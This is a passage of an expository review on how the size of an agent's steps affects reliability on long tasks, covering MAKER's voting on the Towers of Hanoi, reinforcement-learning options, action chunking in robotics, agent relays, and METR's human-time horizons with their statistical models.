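The estimate of a 3% failure rate per subgoal is also limited by the accuracy of the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol judged these results, and on the annotated runs it agreed with the human label on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. If its errors were independent, about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals would contain at least one wrong label. The errors probably cluster, as the agents' failures do, which would lower that figure. But a judge that is wrong on about 6% of subgoals can't reliably distinguish an agent that fails 3% of them from one that fails 2%.

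## Changing the size of the steps an agent takes

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had the small open model gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of 100 ledgers, each with 20 transactions. A single agent that worked through each ledger in one conversation got 49 final balances right. If we count every five transactions as one step, each run has four steps instead of 20 and the error rate per step rises accordingly, but the agent still gets 49 ledgers right. Anchan and Sen also ran the same ledgers as a relay, in which the agent wrote a short note after every five transactions and a new agent continued with only the instructions and the note. The relay got 64 ledgers right.

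People use "granularity" to describe both relabelling the steps of a finished run and dividing the work into different steps for the agent to carry out. Relabelling changes only the numbers. Dividing the work differently changes what the model sees, when its output can be checked and how often it makes mistakes. Sinha and colleagues divided the work differently when they varied the number of steps per turn, which is why their models' accuracy changed.

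*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) states that re-dividing a task helps only if the product of the subtasks' success rates exceeds the success rate on the undivided task. Re-dividing can meet this condition if the model does better when given less text, but relabelling can't, because it makes the two values equal by definition.

### One move per call

The most extreme test of small steps is MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one, so the shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In 2025, models that had to write out the whole list of moves usually managed five or six disks and almost never more.

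MAKER calls the model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the run. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt.

For each move, the software collects replies to the same prompt until one answer leads every other by k = 3 votes. It discards replies that exceed 750 tokens or break the required format, because such replies often came with confused reasoning. The full solution contained no errors.

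To see how much voting helps, suppose each valid reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer wins when it has k more votes than the wrong one. If we take any such sequence of votes and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, however long it is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability of winning is

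P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves. Raising the probability of a correct vote to the power of 1,048,575 gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With p = 0.999, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of solving the puzzle rises to 99.9%. Without voting, even a model with p = 0.999 would have practically no chance of solving it.

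A vote needs fairly few valid replies to reach this reliability, about k/(2p − 1), or just over three when k = 3 and p = 0.99. Raising k from 3 to 4 would increase the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Anyone reporting an "error rate per move" has to specify whether it applies before or after the vote, since the two rates can differ by a factor of a million.

The formula also requires p to be above 0.5 at every move, not just on average. If the model were right only 40% of the time at one move, the vote would pick the right answer 23% of the time, so the whole solution could succeed at most 23% of the time. MAKER had some unusually hard moves, one of which took 18 rounds. Discarding long and malformed replies barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

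### Several moves per call

Suppose each call instead asks for m moves. The whole reply is right with probability p^m, and a reply with one particular mistake and no others has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The ratio between these two is still (1 − p)/p, so a vote between them is as reliable as before. But only a share p^(m−1) of replies match either answer, so the system has to collect 1/p^(m−1) replies on average to get one that does.

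A reply with m moves costs about m times as much to generate, but the task needs 1/m as many votes. These effects cancel, and the total cost changes by the remaining factor, p^−(m−1).

| Moves per call (m) | Cost factor at p = 0.99 | Cost factor at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 2.7 |

Very large chunks are clearly unworkable at p = 0.99, but that is a weak argument for making one move per call instead of ten. At p = 0.999, ten moves per call would cost only 1% more, and might even cost less, because the formula leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call. The better argument for single moves is that p may fall as the model writes a longer list, while the formula keeps p fixed.

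The formula also makes large chunks look better than they are, because it assumes that the right answer competes with only one wrong answer. A reply with 100 moves can go wrong in 100 places, so at least 100 wrong answers are about equally likely, and any of them could win the vote. The formula predicts that 100 moves per call would raise the chance of solving the puzzle from 34% to 99% at p = 0.99, because only a hundredth as many votes would have to come out right. With 100 wrong answers competing in each vote, that gain could disappear. The paper acknowledges that its assumption is "much more favorable" to large m.

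### Who chose the move as the step

The MAKER paper assumes that "the definition of step is given a priori", and the prompt supplies the strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out clear instructions a million times, but not that it can divide an unfamiliar task into steps. In preliminary experiments, a version in which models also proposed and voted on the subtasks gave promising results when multiplying large numbers.

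An obvious objection is that a short program can solve the puzzle. The paper replies that the puzzle is meant to test whether a system built from language models can scale to very many steps. This is a fair defence, but the features that make the puzzle easy to program also make it easy to divide into steps. A few lines describe the whole position, the strategy allows only one correct next move, and any two correct replies match exactly.

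A bug fix has none of these features. Two good edits to auth.ts can differ in wording, so software could not count votes by comparing the text. The paper suggests that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but the model would also make errors.

Handing over the work is also harder in a bug fix. Anchan and Sen point out that a million-step chain can succeed only if handoffs cause failure at most about once in a million times, however good the voting is. MAKER can meet this requirement because it passes on the complete position of the disks, but an agent's note about a half-repaired program will usually leave something out.

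### Options in reinforcement learning

Researchers studied the size of an agent's actions long before language models. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed letting the agent choose among "options", courses of action that can last for many time steps. An option has a rule for choosing actions, a condition for stopping and a set of situations in which it can start. An option for opening a door, for instance, covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. It stops when the door is open and can start only where there is a door. A single action is an option that lasts one time step.

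Sutton and colleagues' main example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where each move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time. They added options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options produced good estimates for the whole grid in two rounds, while planning with single moves extended the estimates by only one cell per round.

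Larger steps also restricted what the agent could do. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent could not reach it using the hallway options alone and needed single moves as well.

Describing the same run in options instead of moves relabels its steps. Restricting the agent to choosing among options changes how the work is divided, so the agent makes fewer choices. The length of the task in time steps stays the same, and future rewards are still discounted by time step.

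Five moves in a row all go as intended only 13% of the time, but a hallway option chooses each move according to where the last one ended, so it can correct a stray move. Multiplying the success rates of single moves would therefore give a poor estimate of an option's reliability. A larger option still uses feedback about individual moves, but the agent can no longer switch to another option before the current one ends. Sutton and colleagues show how to restore this ability by comparing the value of continuing with the value of switching at every time step.

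### Horizon bounds in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The horizon H is the number of time steps, with one decision at each. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that mistakes compound because the learner's actions affect which situations it meets later. They derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of H.

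If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each time step, the chance that it departs at least once is at most ε × H. If each time step can earn one point, a departure can lose the learner up to H points. The expected loss is therefore at most about ε × H², which explains the square. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is 10 points out of 100 for a task of 100 time steps, and 40 out of 200 for a task twice as long.

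If the task either succeeds or fails, a departure can at most turn a success into a failure, so the bound becomes ε × H. When ε × H is small, this is nearly the same as the failure rate in the multiplicative model, 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

Larger steps mean fewer decisions and so a smaller H, which improves the bounds only if ε stays the same. But a decision that covers ten actions is presumably harder to get right than a decision that covers one.

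The loss also need not grow with the number of decisions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed learners trained with log loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assume the learner uses one policy at all time steps and can represent the expert's policy. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the total reward has a fixed range, their bound depends on the number of demonstrations but not on H. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the task got longer.

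This is consistent with the multiplicative model, in which the error rate per step is fixed. Foster and colleagues put a bound on how far the learner departs from the expert over a whole run, so the error rate per time step can fall as runs get longer. An error rate measured on learners trained for short tasks may therefore be too high for learners trained on long ones.

### Action chunking in robotics

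A robot arm may need a new target position many times a second, so even a short task involves hundreds of decisions. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, trained cheap robot arms on delicate tasks such as slotting in a battery. Their model uses one observation to predict the next k target positions, called an action chunk, and the robot moves through them in order. They describe this as a "k-fold reduction in the effective horizon".

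The demonstrations were recorded at 50 time steps per second, so a ten-second task has 500 time steps. If the model chose actions in chunks of 50, it would make ten decisions instead of 500. But the robot would then move for a full second without using a new camera image, even if the battery slipped.

Zhao and colleagues also found that new observations arriving abruptly at the start of each chunk could make the robot jerky, so they had the model predict a new chunk at every time step and averaged the overlapping predictions. This brings the number of predictions back to 500, but they found that it helped, which suggests that making fewer decisions isn't the main benefit of chunking.

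*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "delayed" policies, which make a new decision at every time step but base it on an observation from several time steps earlier. A delayed policy therefore uses old information, as a chunk does, without reducing the number of decisions. The table shows success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on Tool Hang, a difficult task from another benchmark.

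| How the robot chooses its movements | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from the latest observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| In chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One at a time, with a fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One at a time, with a random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking, so making fewer decisions can't explain the gain there. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay produced only half the gain, but varying the delay at random produced nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remainder to the way a model trained on chunks learns to predict each movement from several different earlier observations. They say that using all these predictions makes the model more robust.

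Old observations can help because the robot's mistakes accumulate, so an earlier observation usually looks more like the demonstrations than the latest one does. Human demonstrators also pause, for example after reaching a drawer handle and before pulling it. The current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but a model that predicts from an image taken before the pause can learn when to move.

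The theory also distinguishes acting on old information from making fewer decisions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the horizon. Chunking can prevent this under certain stability conditions, which roughly mean that small disturbances die out. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) argues that the theory assumes stability for the wrong combination of controller and machine.

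Lazzati and colleagues prove bounds on how much errors grow in smooth, predictable systems. If a policy chooses each movement from the latest observation, a task of H movements can multiply the initial error by about 2^H in the worst case. If it chooses movements in chunks of k, the factor is at most about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 movements, chunks of five reduce the worst-case factor from about a million to at most about 1,296. A policy with a delay of five time steps has the same bound as chunks of five, although it makes five times as many decisions.

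### How much to give a language agent at once

Language agents have a different trade-off. Smaller pieces of work keep the model's context short, but every handoff can lose information. Anchan and Sen express both effects as hazards. Let a be the increase in a step's hazard for each earlier step in the context, and b the hazard that a handoff adds. If each agent does m steps, an average step has about m/2 earlier ones in its context, which adds a × m/2 to its hazard. Spreading the cost of the handoff over m steps adds b/m. The sum is smallest when

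m = √(2b/a)

In their illustrative example, a = 0.002 and b = 0.02, so each agent should do four or five steps. If a is zero, dividing the work only adds handoffs, so a single agent should do everything.

On the ledgers, a was clearly above zero. The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong when it was over 36,000. The relay's lead over the single agent was only just statistically significant on ledgers with 20 transactions, but it was clearer on longer ones. With 50 transactions, the relay got 18 of 100 ledgers right and the single agent got 4. With 100 transactions, the relay got 10 right and the single agent got none.

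Anchan and Sen estimate from their measurements that the best size is 4.8 transactions per agent, close to the five they had already chosen. But they tested no other size, and the estimate is very uncertain. Their data are consistent with any handoff hazard from zero to 0.18, which would put the best size anywhere from one transaction to about eleven.

The value of a also depends on what counts as a failure. In another test, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model gave wrong answers about 5% of the time at every length, but the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5% as the text got longer. This test therefore gives a reason to divide the work only if the answer line matters, for example because another program has to read it.

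In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) compared several step sizes. Each of 40 invented sales required the same five decisions about value-added tax: what kind of product it was, which country's rules applied, what the rate was, whether an exemption applied, and whether the buyer or the seller owed the tax. Santos kept the tools and the model the same and changed only how many of these decisions each agent made.

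When one agent made all five decisions, 72% of the final answers were correct. This rose to 77% with five agents making one decision each, and to 83% with each of two intermediate arrangements. Under the multiplicative model, the error rate per decision is 6.4% with one agent, 5.1% with five and 3.7% with the intermediate arrangements, although the decisions were identical.

The pattern fits the view in the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) that no depth of decomposition suits every task. But the evidence that a middle size is best is weak. The leading arrangement's advantage over five agents did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent with a matching token budget scored 6.5 points below the leading arrangement, a gap that could be chance, so some of the advantage may have come from using more tokens.

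Dividing the work differently also changed where errors occurred. The agent with all five decisions tended to go wrong first in choosing the country, while the five separate agents tended to go wrong at the last decision, which depends on all the others. When Santos inserted one false but correctly formatted record, every arrangement did worse, and the most finely divided ones declined most. An agent that makes only one decision presumably has little information to help it notice an earlier mistake.

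## Human completion time as the unit

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. This makes it possible to compare tasks whose steps have no common measure, such as the decisions in a tax case and the moves in a disk puzzle. It also puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale without dividing either into steps.

### From a task to a number of minutes

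*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People take about three seconds to complete one of the shortest, which is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. They need nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data by rules they must infer from examples, and eight hours to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

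METR contracted professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

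These lengths are based on few observations. Excluding 66 tasks that take seconds, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts, and 286 succeeded. That is roughly seven attempts and three or four successes for each task that people tried. Researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks. Seven machine-learning tasks count as eight hours by definition, and an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached in about that time.

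METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the other 26. Task lengths are therefore least certain for the tasks that matter most in testing strong agents.

### From minutes to a time horizon

A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR runs the agent six times on each task, marks each run as a success or failure, and fits a logistic curve:

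P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. The formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β to 1.

An agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has 1 to 2 odds of success on a two-hour task, so it succeeds 33% of the time. It reaches an 80% success rate, or odds of 4 to 1, on 15-minute tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, came close to this example, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

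The 50% success rate in a time horizon describes a group of tasks more than any one task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if it fails a two-hour task once, its chance of succeeding on a second attempt is well below 50%.

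The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. This is doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

### Choices that lengthen or shorten tasks

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. If somebody gives up after six hours, the task would presumably have taken them longer than that, but the average includes only the people who finished. METR excluded failures because they often had causes unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failures into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

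The geometric mean also gives lower figures than an ordinary average. For the two people who took one and four hours, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours, a quarter more than the geometric mean. One of the method's authors estimates, in a note for METR on its limitations, that using ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%. The same author writes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. Less experienced people would presumably be slower.

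Contractors start without knowing the code, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and this lengthens their completion times. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect on issues in METR's software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

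An error that changes all task times by the same proportion only changes the units. If every task time were 25% longer, every horizon would be too, and forecasts would stay the same for new tasks timed in the same way. Forecasts can mislead when a user supplies a time measured differently. Suppose a maintainer expects to fix an issue in 30 minutes and considers giving it to an agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1. The formula gives an 80% chance of success. But a contractor might need between 2.5 and nine hours for the same issue, and at those lengths the formula gives 44% and 18%.

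ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test what would happen if METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, which would distort the trend as well as the level.

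The choice of tasks matters about as much as the timing. When METR moved to its larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Assuming a constant hazard, the two GPT-5 horizons imply that its error rate fell from 0.50% to 0.32% per human minute, although the model was the same.

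### What counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. Searching ten million words for a few facts isn't a long task either. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

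The multiplicative model has no such rule. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of solving each maths problem and all thousand answers must be right, it has only a 37% chance of success. METR's curve can't give this forecast from the total human time, because the task's length is one hour by definition. The user has to find the success rate for one problem and raise it to the power of 1,000.

The exclusion makes sense for measuring ability, since failing problem 612 has no effect on problem 613. But it makes task length partly a matter of judgement. A week-long programming project might consist of five features that five people could build separately and then combine. One researcher could count it as a 40-hour task, and another as five eight-hour tasks plus a short one to combine the features.

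### The horizon as a half-life

Ord's 2025 constant-hazard model relates task length in minutes to steps. If a task is a chain of subtasks that each take a person the same time, and the multiplicative model holds for them, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes gives a hazard of ln(2)/59, or about 1.2% per human minute. A subtask that takes a person ten minutes would fail 11% of the time. The main attraction of the unit is that we can calculate this without knowing what the subtasks are.

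The half-life also explains why an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete only a quarter of its two-day tasks, even though the second day's work is no harder than the first's.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. However, Kwa and colleagues report that the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. If noise were the only cause of the gap, some models should have ratios above 0.32.

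Human success rates fitted a constant hazard even less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data might mix people of different ability.

After Hamilton's analysis, Ord accepted that the hazard falls over the course of a task, which changes the forecasts. Agents do better than a constant hazard predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The shape parameter of Hamilton's curves changed little from older models to newer ones. Newer models improved because their hazard was lower by the same factor at all task lengths.

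### Minutes as a rough count of subtasks

Human completion time may matter only because longer tasks tend to contain more subtasks and so make more demands on people, such as knowing a software library, finding the right file or designing a test. If so, this time is a noisy count of those demands, since some take a minute and others an hour.

Suppose the demands in some field come from a large pool, and an agent can't meet 2% of them. A task with 34 demands then has about a 50% chance of containing only demands the agent can meet. As in the multiplicative model, the success rate across many tasks falls as 0.98^n, where n is the number of demands. But here the randomness comes from which task the agent receives, so retrying a failed task would fail at the same demand. A better agent fails to meet a smaller share of the pool, so it has a longer horizon.

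On this reading, a step is a distinct demand on the agent, and repeating it adds to the human completion time without adding risk of failure. Checking 200 invoices takes a person ten times as long as checking 20, but an agent that can check one may be able to check them all. A count of these steps could also miss the work of coordinating many subtasks in a long task, because no single subtask requires it.

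GPT-5's results fit this reading fairly well. Suppose that on the tasks with mixed results, each run has a 50% chance of success. Then two runs at the same task would both succeed on about 42% of all tasks near the horizon (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4). If every task had a constant hazard and the runs were independent, the success rate on tasks twice as long would also be 42%, but it is 33% on METR's curve when β is 1. The gap suggests that many failures come from the task itself and would recur on another attempt. This might also explain why Zhao's test on repeated runs suggested a rising hazard for some of the strongest models.

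### Length as a difficulty rating

Jacob Hilton proposed an alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton assumes, as a crude approximation, that only the hardest subtask matters.

The agent and the task each draw random numbers from the same distribution. The task's numbers represent the difficulty of its subtasks, so a longer task draws more numbers, and a more capable agent also draws more. The agent succeeds if its highest number is above the task's highest number. If the agent draws a numbers and the task draws b, each of the a + b numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all. The agent drew a of them, so it succeeds with probability a/(a + b). If b is proportional to human time, this becomes

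P(success) = h / (h + t)

which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. The Bradley–Terry model describes contests such as chess in the same way, by giving each player a score and making the odds of a win equal to the ratio of the scores. Human time acts here as the task's score in a contest with the agent, and the formula doesn't multiply any chances along a chain.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the formula gives a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. The chance is higher because an agent whose best number beats everything in the first hour of work will probably also beat everything in the second.

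Hilton ran METR's code to test the prediction that β is 1. The fitted values for 14 models ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5 and averaged 0.86, while the value for people was 0.56. Random errors in the human times would flatten the curve and could explain why most values were below 1. With three or four successful attempts per task, such errors are surely present, but nobody knows whether they are large enough to explain the low values.

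Hilton points out that a constant hazard does not account for the agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that the difficulty rating does not account for failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that a more natural model would be a chain of subtasks with different chances of success. If the chances were all equal, this would be Ord's own model. If one subtask were much harder than the rest, the result would depend almost entirely on that subtask.

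### Telling the curves apart

The three curves below all give 50% at the horizon. The last column uses the shape of 0.6 that Ord reports from Hamilton's analysis.

| Task length as a multiple of the horizon | Constant hazard | Difficulty rating (β = 1) | Falling hazard (Weibull, shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
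| 2 | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 6% | 3% |

For task lengths between a quarter of the horizon and twice the horizon, the curves differ by at most about ten percentage points. A difference that small is hard to detect with a few dozen tasks in each range of lengths, especially when tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. In 2025, Ord judged that the exponential fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Hamilton later found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull.

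Results on tasks several times longer than a model's horizon can distinguish a constant hazard from the other two curves. METR has many such tasks for an old model with a four-minute horizon, but few for a model with a five-hour horizon, which would need tasks that take people 20 hours or more. The difficulty-rating and Weibull curves are even harder to tell apart, because they are almost identical at four times the horizon.

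Very short tasks could also help distinguish the curves, which imply different horizons at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes under a constant hazard, three minutes under the difficulty rating and 16 seconds under the Weibull curve. Using the curves Hamilton fitted to METR's data, Ord found that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's. According to an estimate in METR's note, measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

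Even a perfect curve wouldn't show whether long tasks fail because of their number of steps or because of their hardest one, since a chain of steps with unequal risks can produce curves of many shapes. A direct test would keep the hardest part of a task and add easy parts to it. If the hazard per human minute is constant, success should fall with every addition. If only the hardest part matters, success should stay the same. If distinct demands matter, success should fall only when an addition brings a new demand.

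Wang, Bai and colleagues came close to running this test when they added permission checks and filters to tasks. Success fell sharply, which favours some kind of chain model over the hardest-part model. But the additions may also have made the instructions harder to follow, and nobody measured how difficult each addition was on its own.

### The latest horizons

METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the longest horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

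*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

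If we treat a 40-hour working week as the half-life, the hazard is about 0.03% per human minute, a fortieth of the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If researchers overestimate the length of long tasks but measure short ones correctly, the error changes the shape of the curve as well as the horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a true half-life of 20 hours. It will succeed 50% of the time on a task that takes people 20 hours, but if the task's length is estimated at 40 hours, a constant hazard predicts 25%. The hazard would then seem to fall on long tasks only because the estimates were too high.

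## How well human time predicts AI success

A forecast based on human minutes works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In METR's curve, all tasks of the same length have the same chance of success, and every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and their results depend a good deal on which tasks they used.

### Estimating difficulty from AI results

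Testing the assumptions requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from a clock. Item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, provides one. A student who scores 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, so raw scores are a poor guide. The theory instead gives each student an ability a and each question a difficulty d. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

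P(correct) = σ(a − d), where σ is the logistic function used in METR's curve

The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 88% if ability is two units higher, and 12% if it is two units lower.

Nobody observes a or d directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded answers most likely. Suppose the students are AI models and the questions are tasks. Model A solves task X half the time and task Y 12% of the time, while model B solves task Y half the time. A's results imply that Y is two units more difficult than X. B must then be two units more able than A, and should solve X 88% of the time even if it has never attempted X.

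METR's curve has the same form, with ability β × ln h and difficulty β × ln t, but METR computes a task's difficulty from human time alone. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, then examined how that difficulty relates to human time.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In their main model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a part that depends on the logarithm of human time, a part shared by the task's family of similar tasks, and a part specific to the task. The first part is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can rise or stay flat but not fall as human time increases. METR's method would make it a straight line.

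The spline is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. METR's single-step tasks take people up to a minute, and the flat stretch begins soon after that, so the change from single-step to longer tasks may be part of the cause.

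An error rate per human minute makes little sense in this range. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of two-minute tasks and, because difficulty hardly rises, on about 60% of 30-minute tasks too. The fitted error rate is 22.5% per minute for the short tasks and 1.7% for the long ones. The first rate would predict a success rate of 0.05% on the 30-minute tasks.

To test the spline on unfamiliar tasks, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using curves fitted to the other four. They judged the predictions by four scores, such as the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, and weighted the tasks in three ways. The spline did better than a straight line on all 12 combinations. This is good evidence, but weaker than 12 separate tests would be, because all the scores used the same data. Much of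 the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line nearly coincide.

The flat stretch has little effect on METR's ranking of models. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's chart may thus be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's 228 tasks end.

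### Runs that succeed or fail together

Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of METR's repeated runs at the same task and found that in 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If human time determined the chance of success and each run were an independent draw, the figure would be about 60%.

Many sets of repeated runs would all succeed or all fail simply because the task is far too easy or far too hard for the agent. Tasks near an agent's horizon are more informative. On METR's curve, GPT-5 has a 40 to 60% chance of success on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. With those chances, six independent runs at the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3 to 5% of the time. But according to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks and never solved another third.

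This supports the view that many failures come from the task itself and would recur on another attempt. An error rate per minute can still forecast what share of a large batch of tasks the agent will complete, but it overestimates how much retrying helps. Suppose a user can recognise a correct result and allows three attempts at a task near the horizon. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time. If instead the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds in half of its runs on the rest, the figure is 62.5%.

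Repeated runs also add less information than they seem to. Six failures at one task provide little more information than one failure if the agent was always going to fail it. Nguyen and Fithian therefore gave each run less weight when a model had many runs at the same task.

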